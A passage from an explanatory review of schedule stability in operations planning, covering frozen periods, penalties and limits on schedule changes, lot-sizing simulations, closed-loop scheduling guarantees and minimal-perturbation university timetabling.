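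A firm can also commit to only part of its plan. It can fix the quantities and leave the dates open (*A graph-based heuristic for the non-stationary stochastic lot-sizing problem under penalty costs*, 2024). Or it can fix the dates on which it checks its stock and order on those dates only if stock is low, so the supplier knows when an order might come but not whether it will. According to *Stochastic Dynamic Programming Heuristic for the (R, s, S) Policy Parameters Computation* (2022), this costs less than ordering on every fixed date and causes less nervousness than full flexibility.

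### Limited capacity and the stabilized cycle

Most of these studies assume that the factory has unlimited capacity in every period. With limited capacity, a factory that falls behind during a frozen period may be unable to catch up afterward. Atadeniz and Sridharan (2020), in *Effectiveness of nervousness reduction policies when capacity is constrained*, simulated freezing, safety stock and the two combined, and confirmed that capacity limits affect how well these policies work.

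The freeze may also matter less than other factors. In *Replanning the Master Production Schedule for a Capacity Constrained Job Shop*, Yang and Jacobs (1999) found that forecast errors, uneven demand, setup times, planned lead times and order sizes all affected backlogs, stock and the number of setups more than the frozen period and the replanning interval did.

Meistering and Stadtler designed the stabilized cycle, a method for limited capacity. It keeps each product's current production cycle frozen unless the product's service level is about to fall too low. The service level is the share of demand met directly from stock, averaged over roughly a year. With a target of 95%, the factory might set limits of 94.5% and 95.5%.

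Suppose customers asked for 47,000 units over the past 47 weeks, and the factory delivered 44,700 of them from stock. It expects demand for another 1,000 next week. Reaching 94.5% of the 48,000 total takes 45,360 deliveries, so it needs to deliver at least 660 units next week. If it expects its stock to cover that many, it keeps the old plan. Otherwise it ends the cycle early and makes a new batch. If it had delivered only 44,400 so far, it would need 960 next week and would break the freeze much sooner. When service is above the upper limit of 95.5% and a new batch is due, the factory plans less safety stock.

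They tested the method on a simulated factory with six products and one shared machine, which was busy 70% or 85% of the time. Each test covered 60 years of 48 periods each. The last column shows the downside deviation, which measures how far individual products fell below the 95% target over a year.

| Method | Setup and inventory cost | Average service level | Downside deviation (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
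| Freeze one period | Baseline | 98.8% | 0 |
| Freeze the current cycle | −21.6% | 95.1% | 1.27 |
| Stabilized cycle | −15.9% | 95.2% | 0.27 |
| Fix everything for 12 periods | +1.7% | 96.3% | 1.76 |
| Fix everything for 48 periods | +7.7% | 95.6% | 6.69 |

The last two rows make full commitment look better than it is, because they exclude the tests in which the factory lacked the capacity to carry out its plans. In the second and third rows, the more stable methods are much cheaper than the flexible one. Part of this saving comes from worse service, since the factory using the flexible method met nearly 99% of demand from stock when the target was only 95%. The costs in the table exclude any harm from late deliveries. A comparison at equal service levels would show how much of the saving comes from avoiding unnecessary batches.

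The stabilized cycle loses about a quarter of the saving from freezing the current cycle, but it removes most of the downside deviation. That could suit a factory whose customers check its service level every year, though the factory needs enough spare capacity to fit in an early batch.

### Why optimal plans can lead to poor execution

The solver found the optimal plan in almost every run of that simulation. Yet of the three factories that replanned every period, the one that always followed the latest plan spent the most. The solver minimized the cost of each whole plan, but the factory carried out only the first period before replanning.

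Gupta and Maravelias, in *Analysis of Deterministic Online Scheduling*, show that this can happen even when there are no surprises. In their most extreme example, a chemical plant plans five hours ahead and replans every hour. Its only task takes an even number of hours, say two, so two runs fit into the five hours with one hour to spare. The plant can sell its product at any time, and the planned profit is the same whether the idle hour comes first or last. If the solver puts the idle hour first every time it replans, the plant never produces anything, even though every plan is optimal. A small bonus for early sales solves the problem.

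That bonus caused overproduction in another example, where one machine makes two products that sell for the same price but one takes longer to make. The plant should make only as much of the slow product as customers have ordered, which is 168 tons a week, or 17 batches of up to 10 tons. When the solver found the optimal plan every hour, looking 12 hours ahead, the plant made 25 batches. Because of the bonus, it sold any surplus of the slow product immediately, so it had to make another batch when the next order came within the 12-hour window.

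When the solver could stop within 5% of the optimum, the plant made only 21 batches and earned more, because the less exact plans by chance left some of the surplus in stock, where it could fill later orders. With a tolerance of 10%, the machine stood idle more often and profit fell. Gupta and Maravelias cut the number of batches to 17 by forbidding surplus sales of the slow product in the first half of each plan. With that rule, stopping at 0% or 5% made no difference.

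Stopping the solver early also did little harm in their other tests. When they minimized cost with a 5% tolerance, the average reported optimality gap was 4.28%, but the plans were only 0.24% worse than the best ones. The cost of the executed schedule rose by 0.22%. The reported gap was large mainly because the solver hadn't finished proving how good its plans were. Each replanning was also a chance to correct earlier mistakes.

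They also challenged the usual view that a plant should replan only after an event such as a breakdown or a new order. Replanning at regular intervals improved the executed schedule even without such an event, because later hours and orders come into view as time passes. The benefit was minimal when the plant already planned 24 or 30 hours ahead. In the longer study *On deterministic online scheduling* (2016), they add that replanning too rarely leads to very bad schedules, and that replanning more often stops helping beyond a certain frequency.

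Zhao and Lee found that replanning less often was better, even when demand was known. They simulated a system in which each new master schedule changed the orders for components. Gupta and Maravelias got their result in a very different setting. They scheduled a whole plant with one model, replanned every one to six hours and counted no cost for changing the plan. A firm whose changes spread to many components or suppliers has more reason to follow Zhao and Lee and replan less often.

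Uncertainty about how long jobs take can also make a good plan turn out badly. Lawrence and Sewell, in *Heuristic, optimal, static, and dynamic schedules when processing times are uncertain*, tested 53 standard workshop problems and found that a fixed sequence that was optimal for the expected job times quickly lost its advantage once the actual times varied. Freezing the order of jobs for long is therefore risky in such a workshop.

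A better model of demand can sometimes make a plan more stable without freezing anything. The chipmaker NXP re-optimizes its production plan for silicon wafers every week, although a wafer takes 10 to 15 weeks to make. In *Improving Plan Stability in Semiconductor Manufacturing Through Stochastic Optimization*, Weijers, Sluijter and colleagues (2025) explain that the plan changes often, partly because several plans can tie for best, as in the lot-sizing example. They replaced the single demand forecast with five possible scenarios and used the solver to find the plan with the best average result. In simulations over 26 weeks, the plans became more stable, on-time delivery stayed about the same and stock was slightly lower. They ran only ten simulations, on popular products from one family.

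Freezing had a less favourable result in the same industry. Weijers and colleagues cite a 2019 study of wafer production by Ziarnetzky, Mönch and Uzsoy, in which frozen periods made plans more stable but reduced expected profit. Weijers and colleagues also describe a 2023 method in which software agents adjust the optimized plan to make it more stable, which raises production costs only slightly.

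### Signs of a badly chosen freeze

*Planning and replanning the master production schedule under demand uncertainty* describes how frequent changes reduce productivity, while a long freeze leads to poor service and the wrong amount of stock. In practice, a freeze that is too long or too short causes shortages, surplus stock and overtime. If it is too long, the factory runs short of products that sell faster than expected and piles up the others. If it is too short, late changes force the factory to rush some parts or take them from other products, and leave it with parts it can't use.

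A planner can tell them apart by checking whether the schedule changed before each shortage. At Hamilton Sundstrand, many newly late parts hadn't been due on the previous week's schedule, which suggests orders were changing too close to delivery. If the late orders had stayed unchanged for weeks while demand rose, the freeze would be the more likely cause.

Routine breaches are another warning sign. If managers break a six-week freeze almost every week, suppliers can't rely on it, and the firm still has to approve each exception. A record of how far ahead the breaches fall would help the firm decide whether to shorten the freeze. If most are in weeks 5 and 6, the firm could cut the freeze to four weeks and lose little actual stability. If most are in week 1 and follow breakdowns or missing parts, a shorter freeze won't help, because the factory would have to change those orders anyway.

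## Charging a penalty for each change

A frozen period rules out every change inside it, however much money the change would save. A planner can instead leave the whole schedule open and add a charge for each change to the objective. The solver then minimizes

original cost + Σ *w* × change

where *w* is the weight on each kind of change, in the same units as the cost. The change can be a count of moved jobs, the hours by which they move or any of the other measures described earlier. As long as the old schedule is still feasible, the solver departs from it only if the changes together save more than they are charged.

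Carlson, Jucker and Kropp introduced this idea to lot-sizing in *Less Nervous MRP Systems*. They charged for only one kind of change, setting up production in a period where the old plan had none. If a setup costs 50 and the charge is 15, an unplanned setup costs 65 and a planned one still costs 50. This kept the calculation simple, because the exact Wagner–Whitin method can use these costs like any others.

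In the earlier lot-sizing example, the factory had planned a batch of 60 units before a fourth period was added to the planning horizon. Switching to 40 units in period 1 and 40 in period 3 would cut costs by 20, but it needs an unplanned setup in period 3. The solver switches if the charge for that setup is 15, but at 25 it keeps the batch of 60 and adds a batch of 20 in period 4. This assumes the charge doesn't apply to period 4, which the old plan didn't cover.

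The 1979 version adds no penalty for cutting the first batch from 60 to 40, although a supplier would probably mind the cut more than the extra setup.

### Charging for cancelled and altered batches

Kazan, Nagi and Rump (2000), in *New lot-sizing formulations for less nervous production schedules*, extended the charge to other kinds of change. To the usual setup and holding costs, their model adds

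Σ *n* + Σ *o* + Σ (*a*⁺ × increase + *a*⁻ × decrease)

*n* is the charge for each new setup and *o* the charge for each cancelled one. The last sum covers batches that are in both plans but differ in size, and charges *a*⁺ for each unit added and *a*⁻ for each unit removed. A cancelled batch of 60 units therefore incurs *o* once, with no further charge for the missing units.

All the charges are lower for changes to later periods. Kazan and colleagues set *n*, the charge for adding a setup, at half the setup cost for the next period and reduced it in equal steps to zero after period 10. Cancelling a setup costs half as much as adding one, and increasing or reducing a batch costs a thirtieth as much per unit. A setup cost of 40 gives the following charges.

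| Periods ahead | New setup | Cancelled setup | Each unit added or removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20 | 10 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 14 | 7 | 0.47 |
| 7 | 8 | 4 | 0.27 |
| 10 | 2 | 1 | 0.07 |
| 11 or more | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the factory above, where a setup costs 50, the charge for a new setup in period 3 would be 20. That is what the switch would save, so under the 1979 version the two plans would tie. Under the newer model, cutting the first batch by 20 units costs another 16.7, so the factory keeps its batch of 60.

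As a side effect, the charges favour cancelling a batch over cutting it by more than 15 units, because a 15-unit cut already incurs the same charge as cancelling. Average demand in most of the tests was between 20 and 30 units per period, so cuts that large would not be unusual. A firm whose supplier would much prefer a smaller order to none would need different charges.

Charging for changes in quantity also makes the problem harder to solve. Without such charges, the best batch always covers the demand of a whole number of periods, and the Wagner–Whitin method is fast because it compares only those batches. If altering a batch is expensive and the forecast drops by two units, it may be best to leave the batch alone and store the surplus. A version of Wagner–Whitin that includes all three charges leaves out that option.

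Kazan and colleagues therefore also wrote the problem as a mixed-integer program, which allows batches of any size. Each period has a yes-or-no variable for the setup, a variable for an increase in the batch and another for a decrease. The increase can't be negative and must be at least *q′* − *q*, the new quantity minus the old. Because increases cost money, the solver picks the smallest allowed value, which is the amount by which the batch grew. If either plan has no batch in that period, a large constant in the constraint removes the charge.

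### What the simulations found

They compared five methods on a single product with no capacity limit. The modified Silver–Meal method in the table is a rule of thumb that extends the first batch one period at a time as long as this lowers the average cost per period, then starts the next batch.

| Method | Changes it charges for | Computing time (seconds) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wagner–Whitin | None | 1.5 |
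| Carlson, Jucker and Kropp | New setups | 1.6 |
| Modified Wagner–Whitin | All three | 1.8 |
| Modified Silver–Meal | All three | 1.0 |
| Mixed-integer program | All three | 3,272 |

Each run lasted 1,040 periods, and forecasts extended between 4 and 16 periods ahead. The setup cost ranged from 20 to 80 times the cost of holding one unit for one period. The tests used six demand patterns, including two in which about half the periods had no demand. Forecasts never changed once made in one set of tests, while in the other every forecast could change in every period.

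With fixed forecasts, the conventional cost (setups plus holding) was very close to the optimum for every method, even with a horizon of only six periods. The accepted losses must therefore have been small. Most of the difference in total cost came from the charges for changes, which dropped quickly as the horizon got longer.

Revised forecasts raised the cost of every method. At a setup cost of 40, each method's total cost was at least 70% higher than the cost of a plan made with perfect knowledge of demand, and its conventional cost alone was at least 20% higher. These percentages aren't accepted losses, because no planner could have had that knowledge.

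Ordinary Wagner–Whitin, which ignored changes, had the lowest conventional cost in almost all cases and the highest total cost in every case. The 1979 version did little better because it left out two of the three charges. When forecasts were fixed, the modified Silver–Meal method usually produced the fewest changes, at a somewhat higher conventional cost, and the modified Wagner–Whitin method was about as good overall. When forecasts were revised, the modified Wagner–Whitin method was better in most cases.

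The mixed-integer program gave nearly the same results as modified Wagner–Whitin at the original charges, despite taking an extra hour of computing. It did better with revised forecasts when Kazan and colleagues doubled all the charges, and its advantage was larger when they multiplied the charge for altered quantities by five.

Kazan and colleagues assumed the values of all these charges, and the ranking depends on them. If changes cost nothing, total cost equals conventional cost, and the method that came last in every case would come first in almost all of them. In their tests, they raised the charges relative to the setup cost but never lowered them, so the results don't show where the ranking reverses.

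The methods also differed more when setups were expensive, partly because of how the charges were set. Doubling the setup cost doubles every charge, while the conventional cost rises by less because the factory makes fewer, larger batches. The simulations are good evidence that planners who know the costs of changing a schedule should include all of them in the model, but they can't measure those costs in a real factory.

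### Which penalty selects which schedule

The best of the five candidate schedules from the machine breakdown depends on the penalty *w* charged per change. Schedule E costs 100 + 11*w* and schedule D costs 101 + 6*w*, so E is cheaper if *w* is below 0.2. Comparing the other schedules in the same way gives this table.

| Penalty per change | Schedule chosen | Changes | Accepted loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
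| Below 0.2 | E | 11 | 0 |
| 0.2 to 0.67 | D | 6 | 1 |
| 0.67 to 5 | B | 3 | 3 |
| Above 5 | A | 2 | 8 |

No penalty selects schedule C, which makes five changes and costs 102.5, because C beats B only if the penalty is below 0.25 and beats D only if it is above 1.5. A planner who would be happy with five changes therefore won't find C by adjusting the penalty.

The number of changes also falls in jumps as the penalty rises. Raising the penalty from 0.19 to 0.21 removes five changes, while raising it from 0.7 to 4.9 has no effect. A planner who tries penalties of 1, 2 and 4 and gets schedule B every time might conclude that the penalty isn't working, or that B is the only sensible answer.

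Even a penalty of 0.01 per change makes the solver pick E over the schedule with the same cost but 15 changes, so the planner doesn't need to solve twice. The penalty has to be small enough that it only breaks ties.

### Setting the weights

When a change has a direct cost, that cost is the best weight. A cancelled order may carry a fee, and an order brought forward may need express delivery. If a law or contract sets a payment for changing someone's shift, that payment can be the weight. Lin and colleagues' method, described earlier, calculates the cost of a change from the product's components, giving weights that rise as production approaches. Kazan and colleagues use a straight line as a simpler guess at the same pattern.

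The penalty weight should include only costs that the change causes and that the objective leaves out. Suppose late changes usually lead to overtime, and the objective already includes the cost of overtime. If the planner also adds typical overtime to the penalty, that cost is counted twice and the solver keeps schedules that it should change.

Many changes have no billed cost, but the planners' own choices can help estimate the penalty for them. If the planners pick B from the five schedules, they are treating each change as worth between 0.67 and 5. If they also once accepted four extra changes to save 6, they valued a change at no more than 1.5, which narrows the range to between 0.67 and 1.5.

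The choices may conflict, with one implying a weight above 2 and another a weight below 1. The planners may be inconsistent, or they may care about something that the count of changes leaves out, such as who is affected. The same may be true of a planner who picks C, since no single weight per change can explain that choice. It would be better to ask the planners what they liked about the schedules they chose before adjusting the weight again.

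The remaining way to set a weight is to try several. A firm can replay the past few months of orders and breakdowns with different weights and record both the changes and the executed cost. It should replay whole months because, on a rolling horizon, each schedule becomes the baseline for the next, so effects that look harmless in a single run can build up. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on modular construction, described earlier, the lowest penalty they tried already removed nearly nine tenths of the changes. Such trials show the cost of each level of stability, but the firm still has to decide which level is worth that cost.

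In models that minimize penalty points, the weight on changes matters only relative to the other penalties. If a change adds 10 points and a missing nurse adds 30, three changes are as bad as one missing nurse. If a manager later raises the penalty for a missing nurse to 60, it takes six changes to equal one missing nurse, and rosters will become less stable even though the weight on changes is still 10.

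The model should compare each new plan with the one that people have seen, which may not be the solver's latest. A firm might publish its plan on Fridays but run the solver every night. If the model compares each night's plan with the previous night's, moving a job on Tuesday and moving it back on Wednesday counts as two changes, even though the job is back where Friday's plan had it.

### Guarantees in chemical plants

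Some researchers propose re-optimizing schedules as often as every hour in chemical plants that make batches of many products using shared vessels and pipes. In *The stochastic robustness of model predictive control and closed-loop scheduling*, McAllister (2022) warns that frequent changes that make no obvious sense can frustrate operators. Citing Kopanos and colleagues' 2008 work on rescheduling, McAllister adds that they can also cause delays, lost performance and even safety concerns, although "no direct economic metric is typically available for this effect."

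The proposed remedy is a rescheduling penalty, which McAllister had studied with Rawlings and Maravelias in 2020. The penalty can differ between changes, but it must be zero for an unchanged schedule. For practical use, McAllister suggests counting changes to the yes-or-no decisions about which task starts on which machine at which time. Moving a start by one hour or ten then counts as two changes, as in the staffing model described earlier.

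Engineers who let a program reschedule a plant automatically want assurance that it won't perform badly, and a penalty for changes might seem to put this at risk. *The inherent robustness of closed-loop scheduling* (McAllister, Rawlings and Maravelias, 2022) describes a way to get this assurance. The planner supplies a reference schedule that the plant could follow indefinitely. Every new schedule must end in the state the reference schedule would have reached by that time, with the same stocks and the same tasks in progress. If nothing goes wrong, the plant's long-run cost will be no higher than the reference schedule's.

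In a simulation in McAllister's dissertation, a version without any requirement about the final state did worse than the reference schedule, even when there were no disturbances.

With a penalty for changes, the solver still never chooses a schedule that is worse on the original objective than continuing the old one. Suppose that continuing the old schedule would cost 100, and a new schedule would cost 97 but carry a penalty of 4. The solver compares 101 with 100 and keeps the old schedule, giving up a saving of 3. If the new schedule costs 95 with the same penalty, its total is 99, so the solver switches and the plant saves 5.

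This reasoning works only while the old schedule is feasible. After a breakdown it may not be, and the solver then has to change something and pay the penalty. It might choose a more expensive schedule because that schedule is closer to the old one. McAllister proves that the long-run average cost can still exceed the reference schedule's by only a limited amount, as long as disturbances are rare enough. The limit has the form

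*p* × (*c* + *r* + *g*) / *b*

where *p* is the probability of a disturbance in each period, *r* is the largest total that the penalty could reach, *g* is how far from the best schedule the solver may stop, and *b* and *c* depend on the plant. Doubling all the weights doubles *r*, so heavier penalties weaken the guarantee. The actual loss may be far below the limit, since few breakdowns would force the plant to change its whole schedule.

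Because the formula includes *g*, the result also covers solvers that stop early. When the old schedule is still feasible, McAllister requires the new one to be at least as good, with the penalty included. A planner can ensure this by giving the solver the old schedule as its starting point.

A scheduler can avoid some unnecessary changes without charging a penalty for them. In *Bayesian dynamic scheduling of multipurpose batch processes under incomplete look-ahead information*, Zheng, Li and Li (2025) consider plants where delays and urgent orders become known only a few hours or days in advance. Their method estimates how likely each planned batch is to be affected, updates the estimates as new information arrives, and reschedules only when the risk becomes unacceptable.

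On four standard test problems, this method had lower long-run costs and fewer disruptive changes than building a new schedule from scratch at fixed intervals. For some kinds of disturbance, it cost less than rescheduling at any of the intervals tested, so in those cases the plant gained stability without accepting a loss. Schedules built from scratch are a weak baseline, though, because nothing discourages the solver from making pointless changes, and a comparison with a well-chosen penalty would be a harder test.

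### When the baseline is a poor schedule

The guarantee that a penalized schedule is no worse than the old one is of little use if the old one was bad. Suppose a depot repeats the same roster every week at a cost of 130. The best roster costs 100 but requires 40 changes. The penalty is 1 per change, and no smaller set of changes saves more than its penalty. A model that plans one week at a time will then keep the old roster every week, because switching to the best one would total 140 with the penalty.

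After ten weeks the depot has spent 1,300. If it had switched at the start, it would have spent 1,040, including the one-off cost of the changes. The weight of 1 may be accurate, but it is a mistake to compare a cost paid once with only one week of a saving that recurs every week.

One solution is to count the savings over the whole time the new roster is likely to stay in use. Another is to run the model occasionally with no penalty and compare the costs of the two rosters. If the unpenalized roster is cheaper by 30 week after week, the depot should consider making all the changes together, with plenty of notice. If the difference is large one week and gone the next, leaving the roster alone is probably better.

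### The cost of unstable forecasts

Many changes to a plan begin with a revised forecast. In *Stabilizing distribution-free probabilistic forecasts*, Van Belle, Wen and colleagues (2026) note that the cost of such revisions is hard to measure, so they built a small simulation in which every revision has a price. In the simulation, a seller must decide how much of a perishable product to stock before knowing the demand. Unsold units are worthless, and any shortage means lost sales.

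The seller can place an order three periods ahead, then revise it two periods ahead and again one period ahead. A unit initially costs between 1 and 2. At the first revision, extra units cost 20% to 30% more, and cancelling a unit costs 30% to 50% of its original price. At the final revision, the surcharge and the cancellation fee both double.

The seller gets forecasts from one of two forecasters, one stable and one unstable. Suppose average demand is 20 and both forecasters' first predictions average 24. The stable forecaster's later predictions would average 22, then 21. The unstable forecaster overcorrects, so its later predictions would average 18, then 21. The two are equally accurate at every stage, so they would score the same on a standard accuracy test.

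The table shows the average profit per period over 10,000 periods.

| Selling price | Ordering strategy | Unstable forecasts | Stable forecasts | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | Most profitable quantity at each stage | 162.46 | 163.81 | 0.83% |
| 10 | Median forecast twice, then most profitable quantity | 162.40 | 164.41 | 1.24% |
| 10 | Wait for the last forecast | 150.67 | 150.67 | 0 |
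| 5 | Most profitable quantity at each stage | 63.61 | 64.96 | 2.12% |
| 5 | Median forecast twice, then most profitable quantity | 63.21 | 65.39 | 3.49% |
| 5 | Wait for the last forecast | 52.26 | 52.26 | 0 |

For the first strategy, the difference is 1.35 per period at both prices. Instability looks more than twice as costly at the lower price in percentage terms only because the difference is divided by a smaller profit.

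Waiting for the last forecast is the worst strategy in the table, even though it removes the cost of revisions. It earns about 11 to 12 less per period than ordering early on the unstable forecasts, because units ordered at the last moment cost 40% to 60% more. At these prices, a seller with unstable forecasts does better by ordering early and accepting the revisions.

Aiming for the most profitable quantity at each stage isn't the best strategy overall, because it doesn't account for later revisions. The seller earned more by starting with a cautious order based on the median forecast when forecasts were stable, but slightly less when they were unstable.

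Van Belle and colleagues chose the prices in their example, as Kazan and colleagues chose their charges, so the size of the benefit applies only to this example. The seller in it also gets stable forecasts without losing any accuracy. A real forecaster may have to give up some accuracy to make forecasts steadier, and some have done so without disclosing how much. Van Belle and colleagues quote an economist's 1987 account of a forecaster who smoothed his predictions because more accurate but jumpier ones "would drive his customers crazy".

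One method applies the change penalty to the forecast instead of the schedule. It trains a neural network to predict the whole range of possible demand, penalizing both inaccuracy and differences between successive forecasts of the same period. The user sets the weight on those differences and can apply it to only part of the range, such as the high values that determine how much stock a firm holds. On two real datasets, the penalty made forecasts more stable without a substantial loss of accuracy.

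## Limiting the number of changes

To set a change penalty, someone has to decide how much worse the original objective may get to avoid one change. Many planners would find it easier to set a limit, such as no more than five moved jobs this week. The solver can then minimize the original objective within that limit.

A planner who only needs a workable schedule can instead ask for the fewest changes that restore feasibility, which is called the minimal perturbation problem. Another option is to set a limit on how much worse the schedule may be on the original objective, and have the solver search for the most stable schedule within that limit.

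The table applies both kinds of limit to the five schedules from the machine breakdown.

| Schedule | Changes | Loss | Change limits that select it | Loss limits that select it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2 | 8 | 2 | 8 or more |
| B | 3 | 3 | 3 or 4 | 3 to just under 8 |
| C | 5 | 2.5 | 5 | 2.5 to just under 3 |
| D | 6 | 1 | 6 to 10 | 1 to just under 2.5 |
| E | 11 | 0 | 11 or more | Below 1 |

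With a limit of five changes, the best schedule is C, because D isn't allowed and B costs 0.5 more. No penalty could select C. It may still be a poor choice, because a sixth change would save another 1.5. The solver's answer doesn't show this, so it is worth solving again with slightly higher and lower limits.

A limit of one would make this problem infeasible, so the planner needs to know the minimum number of changes before setting a limit. A limit also does not penalize changes within it. With a limit of 15, the solver may return the schedule with 15 changes that costs the same as E, unless a tiny penalty on changes breaks the tie. Even with that penalty, the solver will make four more changes to save a trivial amount.

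Loss limits have a different weakness because they require the planner to know the best possible cost. With the earlier lower bound of 98, a schedule within a loss limit of 3 could be 5 worse than the true best.

Goren, Sabuncuoglu and Koc (2011), in *Optimization of Schedule Stability and Efficiency Under Processing Time Variability*, ask for an absolute figure, the longest makespan the decision-maker would accept, and then look for the most stable schedule that meets it. Because they build this schedule before anything has gone wrong, they use a slightly different measure of stability, the sum of the variances of the jobs' finishing times. This sum is small if jobs finish close to their planned times despite breakdowns and slow work. Planners usually work in the reverse order, first finding an efficient schedule and then giving up some of that efficiency by inserting idle time.

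### Writing the limit as a constraint

With *x* and *x′* again as the old and new values of a yes-or-no decision, a limit of *k* changes is

Σ (1 − *x′*) over decisions with *x* = 1, plus Σ *x′* over decisions with *x* = 0, ≤ *k*

The first sum counts the decisions that changed from yes to no, and the second counts those that changed from no to yes. Their total equals the sum of squares used earlier to count perturbations, but this version is linear, so an ordinary integer programming solver can handle it directly.

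*Learning to reoptimize* (Lerouge, Lodi and colleagues, 2026) uses this constraint in a lot-sizing model with breakdowns. In its standard factory, three machines make 30 products, so the first ten periods contain 900 decisions about whether to set up a machine for a product. The new plan may change at most ten of them. Moving a setup from one of these periods to another changes two decisions, so the limit allows only five such moves. Setups after period 10 and all quantities can change freely.

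Lerouge and colleagues count changes from a plan that a simple rule has already repaired after a breakdown. The rule itself changes about eight setups on average, so workers could see about 18 setup decisions that differ from the plan they had before the breakdown.

Every lecture in a timetable must take place, so any old assignment that disappears is replaced by a new one. *Strategic, Tactical and Operational University Timetabling* (Lindahl, 2017) therefore counts only the assignments that disappear, so that a moved lecture counts once. A new room at the same hour counts as a change in this model, whereas Meier and colleagues ignore rooms.

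The model in *Optimal minimal-perturbation university timetabling with faculty preferences* (Kotas, Pham and Koellmann, 2020) reassigns staff when a university cancels classes just before term. It penalizes giving someone a different course, but not giving them another section of the same course at a different hour, which lecturers would probably notice more. In one simulation of an invented mathematics department, a full-time lecturer loses an afternoon class and takes over a colleague's section at 8:10 in the morning, with no penalty for the full-time lecturer's change. The model can also include preferences for particular hours, but in the simulations all hours were rated equally.

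### Searching near the old schedule

El Sakkout, Richards and Wallace introduced the minimal perturbation problem in 1998, and Barták, Müller and Rudová were the first to apply it to university courses. Their method, iterative forward search, works with timetables that break no rules but still have classes to place.

Phillips, Walker, Ehrgott and Ryan (2017) used integer programming on real timetables from the University of Auckland. As Lindahl describes it, they avoid a large model by giving the solver only part of the timetable, called the neighbourhood. If the solver finds no feasible repair there, they enlarge the neighbourhood and try again. If a lecture hall closes on a Tuesday morning, for instance, the neighbourhood might start with the lectures in that hall and the rooms free at the same hours. If that isn't enough, it could grow to include everything scheduled that morning.

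This is fast when a small repair exists, but the first repair it finds may not have the fewest changes, because a swap involving a lecture outside the neighbourhood might have been simpler.

Lemos, Monteiro and Lynce (2020), in *Minimal Perturbation in University Timetabling with Maximum Satisfiability*, used a solver that works with true-or-false statements. Hard statements must hold, and the solver satisfies as many soft statements as it can. If lectures A and B have the same teacher, one hard statement is "A is not on Monday at 10, or B is not on Monday at 10". To minimize changes, a planner can make each old assignment, such as "A is on Monday at 10", a soft statement, so that each one that fails counts as a perturbation. Lemos and colleagues tested their model on real timetables from a 2019 international competition and found that it solved the disrupted versions efficiently.

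Factories may need a new plan within seconds of a breakdown. The simple rule in the study by Lerouge and colleagues cancels all production on the broken machine and keeps nearly everything else the same. It changes few setups but doubles the plan's cost on average, mainly through lost sales. The researchers compared two ways of improving the repaired plan in about ten seconds of computing, both limited to ten flipped decisions.

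The first way was to give the solver the whole problem, which cut the cost of the repaired plan by 12.3% on average. The second used a neural network trained to estimate which setup decisions would change in a good new plan. The solver could then change at most ten decisions, chosen from the 30 most likely candidates in the first ten periods. This cut the cost by 19.7% and gave the better plan in 80% of the tests.

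When the solver could alter only the ten most likely candidates, the results were often worse than with no neural network at all. About two thirds of the network's predicted changes were wrong, so the solver needed some spare candidates to choose from.

The ten-second plans cost 6.1% more on average than plans that took 600 times as much computing. Both sets of plans had to obey the same limit on changes, so this difference doesn't show how much the limit raised costs. Lerouge and colleagues say that the limit was binding, which suggests that allowing more changes would have lowered the cost further, but they didn't measure by how much.

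### Guarantees on cost and change

*Rescheduling for New Orders* (Hall and Potts, 2004) examines which rescheduling problems have fast exact methods when new jobs arrive at a single machine that already has a schedule. In some models, the planner optimizes the scheduling objective under a limit on disruption to the old jobs, while in others the disruption is part of the objective.

Suppose the old jobs take 2, 4 and 6 hours, and the machine does the shortest first because the planner wants to minimize the sum of their finishing times. A one-hour job arrives before work starts. The old jobs are already in the best order, so the planner only has to decide where to insert the new one.

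| Place of the new job | Total of finishing times (hours) | Total delay to old jobs (hours) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fourth | 33 | 0 |
| Third | 28 | 1 |
| Second | 25 | 2 |
| First | 24 | 3 |

If the old jobs may be delayed by one hour in total, the new job goes third. With one new job, a planner can try every place, but the number of combinations grows quickly with more new jobs. For almost every version of the problem they considered, Hall and Potts either found an efficient algorithm or proved that the version is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is guaranteed to stay fast as the problem grows. Whether a version is NP-hard depends on the objective and on how the planner measures disruption.

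Goren and colleagues proved that their problem is NP-hard even without breakdowns and with a simplified measure of stability. They used a special case in which the variance of each operation's duration is a fixed multiple of its average. Minimizing the total variance of finishing times is then the same as minimizing the sum of finishing times in an ordinary workshop, with the variances as durations. That problem was already known to be NP-hard.

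Another line of research settles for schedules that are provably close to the best on both cost and change. Mordechai (2015), in *Optimization and Reoptimization in Scheduling Problems*, uses a definition from Shachnai and colleagues, in which each change has a price and the transition cost is the sum of those prices. An algorithm is an (*r*, *ρ*)-reapproximation if it meets two conditions:

- its schedule costs at most *ρ* times the optimum on the original objective
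- its transition cost is at most *r* times the lowest transition cost of reaching an optimal schedule

Mordechai found (1, 1 + *ε*) algorithms for minimizing makespan on parallel machines, either identical or with different speeds. For any positive *ε* the user chooses, the changes cost no more than the cheapest way of reaching an optimal schedule, and the makespan is at most 1 + *ε* times the shortest possible, or 5% longer when *ε* is 0.05.

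This guarantee can still allow many changes, because reaching the optimum can take many. In the breakdown example, reaching the lowest cost takes 11 changes. A (1, 1.05) guarantee would allow any schedule with at most 11 changes and a cost of at most 105, so B, C, D and E would all qualify, and a planner who hoped for three changes could get 11.

A fixed budget for changes avoids this. Mordechai cites Baram and Tamir (2014), who minimize the total of finishing times on identical machines. One of their algorithms reaches an optimal schedule at the lowest possible transition cost. Another finds the best schedule within a given transition budget, but only for certain classes of problem.

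In practice, a tight limit often makes a problem easier to solve, because the solver has fewer schedules to search. In Lindahl's experiments with university timetables, 77% of the runs took less than ten seconds, but a run could take six hours when many changes were allowed. The solver therefore often comes closer to the optimum of the tightly limited problem than to that of the unlimited one, which makes the loss from the limit look smaller than it is.

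### Repairing a published timetable

Lindahl, Stidsen and Sørensen (2019), in *Quality recovering of university timetables*, argue that a repair with the fewest changes often leaves a university with a poor timetable. The thesis version gives the detailed results. It uses 21 timetabling problems based on data from the University of Udine in Italy, each with the best timetable known at the time. A timetable collects penalty points as follows, so lower scores are better:

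- 1 point for each student without a seat
- 1 point for each additional room that a course uses
- 2 points for each class with no other class from the same curriculum directly before or after it
- 5 points for each day by which a course falls short of its minimum number of teaching days

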